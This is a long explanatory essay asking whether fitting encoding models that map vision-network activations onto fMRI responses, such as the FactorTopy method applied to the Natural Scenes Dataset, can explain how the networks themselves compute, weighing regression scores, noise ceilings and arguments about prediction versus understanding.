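# Can mapping a neural network onto the brain explain how the network works?

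## The black-box problem, brain measurements and encoding models

A brain-to-network mapping is a statistical model fitted to predict measurements of brain activity from the activity inside an artificial neural network. Neuroscientists developed such models to study the brain, but some researchers now use them to describe the network. If the activity of one layer predicts the responses of a brain area known to respond more strongly to faces than to other things, they take this as a clue to what the layer computes. They are interested in this use because of the black-box problem, which is the difficulty of explaining how a neural network arrives at its outputs even when researchers can inspect every number inside it.

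### Neural networks as black boxes

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function (Storrs and Kriegeskorte, 2019, *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*). The output is the unit's activation. Units sit in layers, and in the simplest arrangement each layer takes its inputs from the layer before it. The weights are the multipliers on the connections between units. They usually start as small random numbers, and a learning algorithm adjusts them gradually until the network performs its task. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

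The owner of a network can read every weight, record every activation, remove units and put them back, and repeat the training under other conditions. Storrs and Kriegeskorte point out that nobody has this kind of access to a brain, but they add that a network with many learned parameters may still work by a mechanism that nobody understands. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has about 62 million parameters (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*), and no engineer chose their values. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to how networks are made. They write that developers design the training process, the network acquires its capabilities through training, and in almost all cases the developers do not understand the mechanisms that result.

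Some of the evidence for this gap comes from odd failures. Zhang and colleagues describe changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice but alter a network's answer. They also describe images resembling white noise that networks classify as particular objects with 99.99% confidence. Networks that succeed can be just as hard to understand. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It used Fourier transforms rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers could read the network's weights all along, but they understood its method only in retrospect.

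The parts in a network's wiring diagram are poor units for explaining how it works. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single units often respond to several different kinds of feature, that attention heads (the components through which some networks pass information between positions) do the same, and that some representations in language models may extend across several layers. The last point matters for brain mapping, which often proceeds layer by layer. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the computations inside networks, reports that by late 2025 the field had reached only toy models and small fragments of larger networks. The review also says that it is hard to tell an account of the real computation from one that is merely convincing, and any brain-based explanation has the same problem.

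Many of the networks in later sections are vision transformers, which cut an image into a grid of square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a patch token. They also add a class token, a list that gathers information about the whole image. Each layer then recomputes every token using information from the others. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens and one class token, so a network with 12 layers produces 12 × 197 = 2,364 lists per image. Each position in a list is a channel. In *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, Yang, Gee and Shi (2024) fit a model called FactorTopy that selects among layers, image locations, channels and token types for every point of the visual cortex.

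### fMRI and the visual areas

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, by detecting changes in the oxygen content of blood around active tissue. It gives one value for each voxel, a small cube of tissue that contains a great many neurons. fMRI shows where activity occurs much better than when, because a whole-brain scan takes one to four seconds, far longer than many mental processes (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*). The blood response to a picture also outlasts the picture, so when photographs follow one another quickly, their responses overlap. Analysts use a statistical model to separate the responses and estimate the size of each voxel's response to each viewing, which is the value that encoding models predict.

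Researchers divide the visual cortex into regions of interest (ROIs) according to what each region responds to. The table lists the ROIs that Yang and colleagues use.

| Area | Full name | Responds strongly to |
|---|---|---|
| V1, V2, V3 | first, second and third visual areas | edges and their orientation |
| OPA | occipital place area | scenes, especially for navigation |
| PPA | parahippocampal place area | scenes |
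| EBA | extrastriate body area | bodies |
| FFA | fusiform face area | faces |

Two kinds of scan locate these areas in an individual. In the first, the person stares at a central dot while bars, wedges and rings filled with a colourful texture sweep across the screen. Each voxel in the early visual cortex responds when the pattern crosses a particular part of the visual field. V1, V2 and V3 each contain an orderly map of that field, and the borders between them lie where the map reverses. In the second scan, the person sees greyscale pictures of characters, bodies, faces, places and objects. FFA consists of the voxels in the expected part of the cortex that respond more to faces than to the other categories, and the same kind of comparison locates the other category areas.

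Such a comparison shows that an area has a preference, but not what it computes from a face or whether recognising faces depends on it. Showing that would take other evidence, such as the effects of injury or stimulation. On their project page, Yang and colleagues use the common shorthand that V1 detects edges and neurons in FFA fire if there is a face. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* supports the V1 label, since it reports the implied preference for orientation in responses to natural photographs. The face label is less precise. In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) cite work in which supposedly face-responsive neurons reacted more strongly to artificial images from a neural network than to natural images of faces. They also cite a network-based model that predicts FFA's responses to faces better than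 verbal labels do. "Faces" is therefore an incomplete description of FFA, and explaining a network layer by its match to FFA is incomplete for the same reason.

### The Natural Scenes Dataset

FactorTopy, like much other recent work, relies on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which Allen, Naselaris and Kay introduced in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset* (2022). They screened 14 people and kept the eight with the best data, judged by strength of response, attention to the task and stillness of the head. Each of the eight then completed 30 to 40 sessions in a 7-tesla scanner over a year. The strong magnetic field improves the signal-to-noise ratio, and each voxel was 1.8 millimetres on a side. Each photograph appeared for three seconds, followed by a one-second gap, and participants pressed a button to indicate whether they had seen it before.

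Each person saw between 9,209 and 10,000 different photographs, most of them three times. Across all eight people, the dataset covers 70,566 photographs and 213,000 viewings. All participants were meant to see the same 1,000 photographs, while the rest differed from person to person. Some participants missed sessions, so all eight saw only 515 of the shared photographs three times. Researchers have enough data to fit a separate model for each brain, but eight people are too few to show much about how people vary, a trade-off that Allen and colleagues acknowledge. Yang and colleagues used three of the eight participants.

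The photographs come from COCO, a collection of online pictures in which annotators have marked the objects. They contain much more than the pictures of isolated faces or bodies used to locate FFA or EBA. People are over-represented, and for every participant, at least 90% of the photographs contain two or more of COCO's 80 object categories. A response to a face is therefore usually also a response to other things in the photograph.

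### Building an encoding model

An encoding model predicts brain responses from features of the stimulus. Here the features are a network's activations. The researcher shows a set of photographs to a person in the scanner and feeds the same photographs to an already trained network. For each photograph this gives a response y in a given voxel and a list of activations x₁ to xₚ. A linear encoding model predicts the response as a weighted sum:

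ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ + b

The regression fits a separate set of weights w and a constant b for each voxel, and leaves the network's own weights unchanged. Ivanova and colleagues call this regression the mapping model, to distinguish it from the network that supplies the features. They also give a reason to keep the mapping model simple. When researchers test whether an early or a late layer better matches a brain area, a powerful nonlinear mapping could itself transform the early layer's features into the late layer's, which would remove the difference they want to study.

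Even a linear fit has too much freedom when a network supplies more activations than there are photographs. Many different sets of weights then reproduce the training responses exactly, including their noise, and most of them predict new responses badly. Ridge regression, a common choice in this field according to Oota and colleagues, restrains the fit with a penalty on large weights. It looks for the weights that minimise

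Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₚ²)

where the first sum runs over the training photographs. With λ at zero this is ordinary regression. As λ grows the weights shrink, and the predictions move towards the voxel's average response.

The analyst can choose λ by cross-validation. This involves dividing the training photographs into, say, five parts. For each candidate λ, the analyst fits the model on four parts, measures the error on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been held out once. The analyst uses the λ with the lowest average error for the final fit, then tests the model on photographs that were not used for fitting or tuning. Yang and colleagues instead used a fixed validation set. They divided 27,750 viewings into training, validation and test sets in the proportion 8:1:1, and kept all viewings of the same photograph in the same set.

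Their score for each voxel is R², the share of the variation in the test responses that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the mean of the test responses. If a voxel responds to four test photographs with 0, 2, 4 and 6, in arbitrary units, the mean is 3 and the squared distances from it add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. If the model predicts 2, 3, 3 and 4, its squared errors add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, and R² is 1 − 10/20 = 0.5. A model that predicts 3 every time scores 0. A model that predicts the reverse order, 6, 4, 2 and 0, scores −3, and R² has no lower limit.

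Many studies report the correlation between predictions and responses instead of R², and the two measures can differ. In the example, the correlation is 0.95 because the predictions rise with the responses, even though they vary too little. Varying too little lowers R² but not the correlation. A "brain score" may be either measure, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

Part of every response is noise that no model could predict. The noise ceiling estimates the largest share of the variance that a perfect model could explain. Allen and colleagues derive it from repeated viewings: whatever changes between viewings of the same photograph counts as noise. With s for the ratio of signal to noise in standard deviations, and n for the number of viewings in each average, their formula is

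ceiling = 100% × s² / (s² + 1/n)

For a typical voxel in the visual cortex, they report a ceiling of 36% for averages of three viewings. Solving for s² gives about 0.19, and setting n = 1 then gives a ceiling of roughly 16% for single viewings. *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* averages the repeats, whereas Yang and colleagues predict single viewings and report R² without dividing it by the ceiling. The highest score in their comparison of network sizes, 0.132, is low compared with 1 but fairly high compared with the 0.16 ceiling. This comparison is only rough because the two figures come from different participants and voxels.

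The ceiling depends on how researchers process the scans and what they count as signal. Allen and colleagues processed their scans in three increasingly elaborate ways and found very large gains in the ceiling from each to the next. They also assume that the photograph alone determines the signal, so their formula treats the effects of memory as noise. But their participants were performing a memory task, and in several of them nearly the entire cortex responded differently to remembered and new pictures.

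Allen and colleagues fitted their own encoding models to areas V1 to V4. A simple bank of edge filters explained a substantial part of the responses. AlexNet's activations did better, and a network they trained from scratch on brain data from several people did slightly better still. For that last network, a voxel's score closely followed its noise ceiling, so a map of brain scores across the cortex partly shows where the scanner obtained a clean signal.

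### Two uses of the fitted model

Most researchers use encoding models to learn about the brain. They compare several networks, or several layers of one network, to see which features best predict activity in a brain area. Storrs and Kriegeskorte describe a related comparison in which the later layers of a network trained to name objects outperformed 27 simpler computer-vision models at predicting how the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual region, represents objects. Researchers can also use a sufficiently accurate model to run thousands of simulated experiments, then test only the most informative predictions on people. Ivanova and colleagues observe that for simulation, it does not matter which features the model uses as long as its predictions come close to the noise ceiling.

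Yang and colleagues instead take the functions of the visual areas as given and use them to explain what the network computes. The regression can be the same, but accurate predictions are no longer enough, because the explanation depends on which layer, token or channel received the weight for a voxel. Ivanova and colleagues warn that such weights are difficult to interpret when features are correlated or when the regression includes a penalty. Correlation is likely here because activations in neighbouring layers of a network tend to be similar.

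## Why mapping a network onto the brain might explain either one

Yang and colleagues describe FactorTopy as a tool for mapping large vision models onto the brain, "thus exposing their hidden inside". The fitted model directly produces only predicted brain responses. Using those predictions to describe the network requires an argument, and some of its steps are much safer than others.

### From brain labels to network labels

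The argument runs as follows:

1. Some brain regions have known functions.
2. The activations in one part of a network predict how such a region responds to new images.
3. That part of the network therefore carries information similar to the region's.
4. The label for the region's function therefore also describes that part of the network.

For instance, if layer 9 of a network predicts activity in the FFA better than the other layers do, a researcher would conclude that layer 9 has to do with faces.

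To support the premise about known functions, Yang and colleagues write on their project page that each visual region has specialised functions, that processing is hierarchical and largely feed-forward, and that representations become more abstract from V1 onwards. This is a reasonable rough picture, but the labels are incomplete, as the case of FFA showed, and the hierarchy is not a simple chain. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) point out in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that about a third of all possible pairs of areas in the primate visual system are connected, so signals can skip stages or travel backwards. A layer that matches V2 may therefore not perform a second stage of processing.

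Researchers can measure whether part of a network predicts a brain region's activity, but the answer depends heavily on what they count as success. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against the "single-model-significance fallacy", which is treating one model's better-than-chance predictions as evidence that the model is right. Even a bad model can predict better than chance, especially if it has many fitted parameters. They recommend comparing several models and measuring how much of the explainable variance each accounts for. To explain a network, researchers have to compare its parts, because a good score for layer 9 means little if layers 5 and 7 score almost as well. The result also applies only to the kind of image in the test set. A stricter test would be to fit the model on one kind of image and try it on another.

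It is fairly safe to infer from successful predictions that the network and the brain carry similar information. If the predictions succeed on new images, some property of the images must affect both the activations and the brain responses. It is harder to find out which property. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, which produce different patterns of activity in the retina, in V1 and in high-level visual areas. Being able to tell the pictures apart by a region's activity therefore reveals almost nothing about how the region codes them. They also describe a voxel that responds only to faces. Descriptors unrelated to faces might still predict its response if together they capture the settings in which faces tend to appear. This could easily happen with the mixed scenes in COCO.

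The step from information to a label is the weakest, because the label describes what the region responds to most overall, and a layer's score may come from predicting some other part of the response. Suppose that half of the predictable variation in an FFA voxel's response depends on whether the photograph contains a face, and the other half depends on the photograph's contrast, which is unrelated to faces in these photographs. A layer that registers only contrast could then account for half of the predictable variation and score well for FFA, but it would be wrong to label that layer "faces".

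### Information, representation and computation

A good fit can suggest three conclusions. The most cautious is that the network and the brain region share information, meaning an observer could learn about the same property of the images from either one.

A stronger conclusion is that the network and the brain share a representation, which also involves the format of the information and what each system does with it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas count a pattern of brain activity as a representation only if it serves to convey information to other regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) similarly requires that an observer can decode the content consistently and that changing the activity changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. An encoding model doesn't test how the brain or later layers of the network use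 the information.

The strongest conclusion is that the network and the region share a computation, so that both get from the image to the response by the same steps. This does not follow from shared information. For example, two programs can add up the whole numbers from 1 to n in different ways. Program A keeps a running total (1, 3, 6, 10, ...), while program B calculates n(n + 1) and halves it. For n = 100, program A performs 99 additions, while program B gets 10,100 and then 5,050. Their answers are always the same, so a regression from one program's answers to the other's would have an R² of 1 for any set of values of n. Program A's answer would also perfectly predict the product that program B halves, because that product is always twice the answer, even though program A never calculates it.

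By the same reasoning, a network layer that did what FFA does would probably predict FFA well, but a layer could also predict FFA well for other reasons. Ivanova and colleagues likewise distinguish mapping models from models of brain function, which aim to mimic what neurons compute and are not fitted to neural data. A high score for a mapping model does not make the network behind it a model of brain function.

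Formats can also differ when predictions are identical. Suppose network A has a unit f that responds to faces and a unit o that responds to outdoor scenes, while network B has two units whose activations are f + o and f − o. A voxel that responds only to faces gets all its weight from f in network A. In network B it gets a weight of ½ on each unit, because

½(f + o) + ½(f − o) = f

Both networks predict the voxel perfectly, but only network A has a unit for faces. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the term "feature fallacy" for treating a successful prediction as evidence for the particular features used to make it.

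*Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) tests for differences of this kind with sparse regression, which predicts a response from a limited number of units. For V2, the models differed mainly in how much information their few most predictive units provided. Each additional unit improved the predictions by about the same amount in every model. A score based on all the units could hide that difference.

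In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen and colleagues review experiments in which the researchers knew the right answer because they had set the tasks. In one, a small network learned to report two features of a string of binary inputs. The easy feature could be found from a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one depended on them in a highly nonlinear way. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs, and its last step was the same type of classification for each. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard feature only about 5%.

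This imbalance affects comparisons between networks. The researchers used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two systems by which stimuli each treats as alike, without matching individual units. By this measure, a network trained on both features was very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features were less similar to other networks trained on the same features than to networks trained on easier ones. Ranking these networks by similarity would have been a misleading guide to which ones did the same job.

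Lampinen and colleagues attribute part of the imbalance to networks' tendency to learn simple features first. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance. Another cause is that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several ways that no linear transformation can convert into one another. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and still predict each other poorly. An extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step of the calculation has an encrypted counterpart, but an observer can't read it without the key.

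Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that practical constraints may push both brains and networks towards simpler formats. They also stress that the easy features in their experiments contributed to the networks' behaviour. A network trained on both features resembled one trained on only the easy feature because they shared part of their computation, but this resemblance doesn't show that the rest of their computation was the same.

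### Explaining the brain with a network

Researchers more often use the network to help explain the brain. For example, they can generate an image that should produce a strong response in a chosen brain region, then show it to people in a scanner. Shinkle and Lescroart did this with Inception V3, a network trained to classify objects in photographs, in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025). They credit Bashivan and colleagues with earlier work of this kind on neurons in area V4 of macaque monkeys.

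Shinkle and Lescroart passed frames from film clips, for which they had fMRI responses, through Inception V3. They reduced each layer's output to roughly 5,000 numbers and used the resulting features, about 78,000 in total, to predict each voxel's response with ridge regression. They then treated the regression weights as an extra layer at the end of the network. Starting from random noise, an algorithm adjusted the pixels 2,500 times to increase the predicted response. The resulting images contained eyes and mouths for voxels in FFA, and things like buildings and streets for scene-selective voxels.

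To test the predictions, the researchers made images for five whole regions: V3, FFA, EBA, the lateral occipital area (LO) and the scene-selective retrosplenial complex (RSC). Two people then viewed them in the scanner. In four of the five regions, the images made for that region produced a stronger response than the other images. The difference was statistically significant in EBA, FFA and RSC for one person, but only in FFA for the other. The researchers also made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four different people. This time the difference was significant in V3, EBA and FFA.

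The abstract's claim that the images "reliably drive activity in targeted regions" seems a little strong for the full set of regions, though the result for FFA held up each time. The test is demanding because the images look very different from the film clips used to fit the model. Success suggests that the model picked up something that affects FFA's response. It does not show that Inception V3 processes faces as FFA does, and the experiment did not depend on that, because the model only had to predict which images would drive activity. People worked out what FFA prefers by looking at the images and recognising parts of faces, and the researchers acknowledge that their description of the images' content is qualitative.

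In *A Convolutional Neural Network Interpretable Framework for Human Ventral Visual Pathway Representation*, Xue, Wu and colleagues attach concepts to voxels more systematically. They use a voxel's fitted weights to combine a network's activations into a map of each photograph that shows which parts should drive the voxel. They then measure how much these parts overlap with the outlines of things such as people. They say they needed such a method because the networks that best predict brain activity are themselves black boxes.

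### One black box for another

Some critics see this as a reason to doubt the whole approach. If nobody understands either the brain or the network, using one to predict the other may replace one black box with another. *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, by Crook and Kästner, presents and responds to a version of this argument by the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta. She compares a simple method from 1986 for estimating arm movements from motor cortex activity with a later neural network that does a similar job. The older method rests on false assumptions, but scientists can see how it works, while the network is more accurate but much harder to follow. Chirimuuta concludes that neuroscience faces a trade-off between accurate prediction and understanding. In her view, writing out the network's equations would not remove the trade-off, because they would be nonlinear and have too many terms for anyone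 to grasp intuitively.

Crook and Kästner accept that complex models are harder to understand, but they distinguish understanding a model from using it to understand something else. On their account, someone understands a phenomenon to the extent that they can roughly predict it without exact calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it, and intervene to control it, or at least say how. A person may understand a phenomenon better with a complicated model they only partly grasp than with a simple one they grasp completely.

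Crook and Kästner illustrate this with a system whose behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two quantities. He understands the model perfectly, but his predictions are very inaccurate. Alice's model uses all five factors with different weights. She gets some of the sums wrong, mixes up the weights and always leaves out the fifth factor, but her predictions are still better than Bob's. They conclude that Alice has the better understanding of the system, other things being equal.

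This leaves open how to get an explanation out of a network with millions of parameters. Crook and Kästner propose a cycle of research in which scientists train a network on a task that matters to an animal, check whether it behaves like the animal, and use interpretability methods to work out how it does the task. The scientists then turn the findings into hypotheses about the brain and test them by other means. Crook and Kästner cite research on InceptionV1, an image classifier, as evidence that the interpretability stage is possible. The part that detects curves has more than 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences and rebuild it by hand.

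Other neuroscientists disagree about how much weight to give prediction. Leyla Tarhan writes in *Predicting the Brain Doesn't Mean Understanding It* that she would give up some predictive power for principles simple enough to explain to another person. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) puts more emphasis on accuracy, arguing that earlier models built around particular interpretable features consistently failed to predict large-scale neural activity, and that researchers can use predictive models and still look for interpretable explanations.

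Crook and Kästner seem to be right that there is no general conflict between prediction and understanding. But their defence applies less easily to using brains to explain networks. A partial understanding of her model is enough for Alice because the model is a tool for understanding the system. Crook and Kästner say explicitly that models are not usually the final object of study in neuroscience. For Yang and colleagues, the network is the object of study, so any part of it that remains obscure is a part they have failed to explain.

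Another difference is that Alice's model predicts the behaviour of the system she is trying to understand, while a brain-to-network mapping predicts brain responses. The mapping's accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well anyone can predict the network's outputs. To meet Crook and Kästner's own standard, a researcher would have to use the mapping to predict how the network will treat a new image, or what will happen if someone removes the layer that matches FFA. The researcher could test these predictions with experiments that change the network, but not with a brain score.

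Their research cycle also depends on interpreting the network before using it to explain the brain. Using the brain to explain the network instead risks circular reasoning. If the best description of FFA is itself a network-based model rather than a verbal label, saying that a network layer resembles FFA explains little about the layer.

A more limited idea does carry over. Crook and Kästner hold that scientific understanding draws on many partial sources, each of which constrains how researchers interpret the others. A match with FFA could be one such source for a network. It might suggest that a layer is worth testing with faces, or count against a proposal that the layer responds only to texture. The map would then be a source of hypotheses, and researchers would need other evidence to decide between them.

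### What the score leaves out

Even as a source of hypotheses, the map can miss much of the network. R² measures how much of the brain's variance the network accounts for, and it can be high even when the brain accounts for little of the network's variance.

Suppose a layer has 100 channels that vary independently and by the same amount, and the voxels in a brain region respond only to different mixtures of ten of these channels, with no noise. With enough data, the layer predicts every voxel perfectly, so the average R² is 1. If there are enough voxels, predicting the channels from the voxels gives an R² of 1 for those ten channels and 0 for the other 90, an average of 0.1. Replacing the 90 channels with completely different ones would leave the score for predicting the brain at 1.

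Some recent studies fit the mapping in both directions. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) uses ridge regression to predict each recorded neuron from a network's activations ("forward predictivity") and each network unit from the recorded neurons ("reverse predictivity"). It calls the 20% of units that the neurons predict best "common units" and the 20% that they predict worst "unique units". An ordinary brain score can miss the unique units completely, which matters for anyone trying to explain the network. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) also fits in both directions, on the grounds that this is how one would compare the brains of two animals.

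The direction of the mapping can also affect the apparent order of the layers. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) predicts network activations from five people's fMRI responses and compares how well each brain area predicts each layer. For AlexNet, V1 and V2 best predicted layers 1 to 4, and higher visual areas best predicted layers 6 to 8. The order was less clear for a more recent image classifier and for a vision transformer. In the transformer, V3, an early visual area, best predicted layers 7 and 8.

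A low reverse-prediction score does not prove that a network feature is absent from the brain. Voxels are coarse and noisy, so the feature may be hard to predict from them even if some neurons respond to it. A high score can also be misleading. In the experiment with an easy and a hard feature, a brain region that carried only the easy feature could account for over half of the variance in the layer, even though the network needed the hard feature for one of its two tasks.

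The same experiments suggest why a network could get a fairly high brain score while working very differently from the brain. Lampinen and colleagues note that networks with different designs predict brain responses about equally well, and suggest that simple or common features, which almost any network would learn, may dominate the comparison. If so, a map could look convincing because of features that nearly all vision networks share, and miss what is distinctive about the one being studied.

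The maps that Yang and colleagues make with FactorTopy have the same blind spot. Every voxel gets a place in the network, but some parts of the network may get no voxels. The less a network's computation resembles the brain's, the more of it the map is likely to leave out. A layer that gets little weight might contain features that the brain lacks, or features that another layer supplies equally well, and the map alone does not show which.

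## How a vision network is mapped onto the visual cortex

FactorTopy fits one encoding model to the whole visual cortex at once. A vision transformer with 12 layers, 197 tokens per layer and 768 channels per token produces 1,815,552 activations for each image, so an ordinary linear regression would need that many weights for every voxel. Yang and colleagues avoid this by splitting the choice of activations into parts. For each voxel, the model learns a location in the image, a mixture of layers, a balance between patch tokens and the class token, and weights on a small set of channels. "Factor" in the name refers to this split, and "Topy" refers to the brain's topology, meaning which voxels are neighbours.

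The method grew out of a competition, described in *The Algonauts Project 2023 Challenge* (2023), in which teams used the Natural Scenes Dataset to predict brain responses to test images. An earlier model by Yang, Gee and Shi won. Besides the current image, it used the previous 32 images, the participant's behaviour and the timing of each trial, which raised its score by about 10%. FactorTopy uses only the current image. It predicts responses less accurately as a result, but it is more useful for describing a network, because the network has no access to the participant's memory or button presses.

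### From image to predicted response

Yang and colleagues run every photograph through the frozen vision network and store the activations. They then shrink each layer's grid of patch tokens to 8 by 8, so each cell covers about 28 by 28 pixels of a 224-pixel image.

The next step makes the layers comparable. Channel 5 in layer 2 is unrelated to channel 5 in layer 9, so averaging them would be meaningless. A separate transformation for each layer, Bₗ, therefore converts that layer's tokens into 128 shared channels. All voxels use the same transformations, which the model learns from the brain data along with its other parameters. Each shared channel is thus a combination of the network's original channels that is useful for predicting fMRI responses, and nobody could identify it from the network alone.

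The model then makes four choices for each voxel i:

| Part | Question it settles | Output |
|---|---|---|
| space selector, uᵢ | where in the image? | two coordinates |
| layer selector, ωᵢₗ | which layers? | one weight per layer, from 0 to 1, adding up to 1 |
| scale selector, αᵢ | patch tokens or class token? | one number from 0 (patch only) to 1 (class only) |
| channel weights, wᵢ | which shared channels? | 128 weights, positive or negative |

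The chosen location usually falls between the centres of several grid cells, so the model interpolates, giving nearer cells more weight. With Vₗ for the activations of layer l, the patch features for the voxel are

pᵢₗ = Interp(uᵢ; Bₗ(Vₗ))

Writing gₗ for the transformed class token of the same layer, the model mixes the two kinds of token and then the layers:

vᵢ = Σₗ ωᵢₗ [(1 − αᵢ)pᵢₗ + αᵢgₗ]

The result is a list of 128 numbers. A linear regression turns it into the predicted response:

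ŷᵢ = vᵢ · wᵢ + bᵢ

As an example, take a network with two layers and two shared channels. At the chosen location, the patch features are (4, 0) in layer 1 and (0, 8) in layer 2, while the class tokens are (0, 4) and (4, 0). If α is 0.25, mixing the tokens gives (3, 1) for layer 1 and (1, 6) for layer 2. With layer weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined features are

0.8 × (3, 1) + 0.2 × (1, 6) = (2.6, 2.0)

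If the channel weights are 0.5 and −0.1 and the constant is 0.1, the predicted response is 1.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2. Yang and colleagues standardise each voxel's responses within each scanning session, so the predicted response is 1.2 standard deviations above that voxel's average for the session.

FactorTopy gives each voxel one location and one value of α, both shared across all layers. A voxel therefore cannot combine edges near the left of the image in layer 3 with the class token in layer 11 unless it uses both kinds of token in both layers. GNet, the brain-trained network from Allen and colleagues, is more flexible because it has a separate spatial mask for each layer and voxel. With 12 layers and an 8 by 8 grid, that design needs 768 mask values per voxel, whereas FactorTopy needs two coordinates.

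The space selector also picks only a point, not the size of the area around it. Yang and colleagues explain that the choice of layer or scale accounts for size, since tokens in early layers typically draw on a smaller part of the image. This makes the layer map harder to interpret. A voxel might favour a late layer because it responds to something abstract, or because it responds to a large part of the image.

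### Reading the channel weights

Because the channels are shared across layers, researchers can compare the channel weights of any two voxels. Yang and colleagues group voxels with similar weights into 1,000 small clusters, then repeatedly merge these until 20 remain. They chose the number 20, so it is not a finding about the brain or the network.

They also make pictures of the features that help to predict activity in a region such as V1. They average the layer weights of the region's voxels and use these averages to combine a photograph's patch features across layers. They then reduce the voxels' channel weights to the three patterns that account for most of their variation, and show one in red, one in green and one in blue. Parts of the photograph with similar colours have similar values on the predictive features. The pictures can show that a feature picks out faces or edges, but a person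 still has to decide what they have in common.

### Smoothness across the cortex

If each voxel's location and layers were estimated independently, noise would make many of the estimates unreliable. Neighbouring voxels tend to respond to similar things, so FactorTopy estimates their selections together by calculating the space, layer and scale selections from a voxel's position on the brain. Each selector is a small neural network that takes three coordinates as input, so voxels with nearly the same coordinates get nearly the same output.

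Yang and colleagues describe this as Lipschitz continuity, a mathematical limit on how fast a function can change. For a selector f and two brain positions a and b, it requires

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ K|a − b|

for some constant K. A small K would force neighbours to be almost identical, while a large K would permit abrupt changes. They give no value for K, and their training objective contains no penalty for differences between neighbours. The smoothness comes from the design of the selectors. Before entering the selectors, the coordinates pass through sine and cosine functions, which allow the choices to vary over shorter distances.

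The positions come from an inflated version of the cortical surface, in which the folds are smoothed out. Inflation helps because two points on opposite sides of a fold can be close together in the head but far apart along the cortex. The model's "voxels" are actually 37,984 points on this inflated surface.

The smoothness constraint does not apply to the channel weights wᵢ, so two neighbouring voxels can be mapped to the same layer and location but use different features there. It does apply to the other choices, so if a small area really matches a different layer from its surroundings, the model may give it a compromise between the two. Because the model was built to make neighbouring voxels agree, a thousand of them with the same colour are not a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

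### Colour and confidence

To draw the map, Yang and colleagues colour each voxel according to the layer with the largest weight. A voxel with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 on two layers gets the same colour as one with weights of 1 and 0, so they use brightness to distinguish these cases. Brightness depends on a "confidence" value:

sᵢ = 1 − Σₗ ωᵢₗ log ωᵢₗ / Σₗ (1/L) log(1/L)

Here L is the number of layers. The upper sum is the negative entropy of the weights, where entropy measures how spread out they are. The lower sum is the same quantity for weights spread evenly over all layers.

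With two layers, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a confidence of 0, and weights of 1 and 0 give a confidence of 1. For weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the calculation using natural logarithms is

s = 1 − (0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) / log 0.5 = 1 − 0.325/0.693 ≈ 0.53

Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give only 0.12, so a fairly clear preference can look dim.

The confidence value does not depend on which layers share the weight. An even split between layers 3 and 4 gets the same confidence as one between layers 1 and 12, although only the first split identifies a definite stage of the network. Confidence does depend on the number of layers in the network. An even split between two layers gives 0.72 in a 12-layer network and 0.81 in a 40-layer one. Brightness is therefore not quite comparable between networks of different depths, though the published maps show them side by side.

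"Confidence" is also a misleading name. In statistics, it usually describes how much an estimate would vary with new data. This measure only describes how concentrated the weights are, so a model could put all its weight on the wrong layer and still receive the maximum value.

Yang and colleagues saw something like this during development. The layer selector tended to settle on a single layer too early, after which it could hardly learn anything else. They therefore added a temporary term to the training objective that rewarded spreading the weights across layers, and reduced it to zero over the first 6,000 steps. When they removed it too soon, the selector chose the last layer for every voxel. The formula gives such a map nearly perfect confidence everywhere, but its predictions were worse. For CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, R² was 0.093 when the term was removed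 after 2,000 steps, compared with 0.131 after 6,000.

They acknowledge that this term affects the confidence values, and use 6,000 steps for every network to keep the comparison fair. This is sensible, but the same setting may affect networks differently if their layers differ in other ways. For DINOv2, a network trained without labels, shortening the period to 2,000 steps reduced R² only from 0.126 to 0.113.

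### Data and fitting

Yang and colleagues fit a separate model to each of the three participants. They split the 27,750 viewings 8:1:1, which leaves about 22,200 for training and 2,775 each for validation and testing. All the scores below are raw R².

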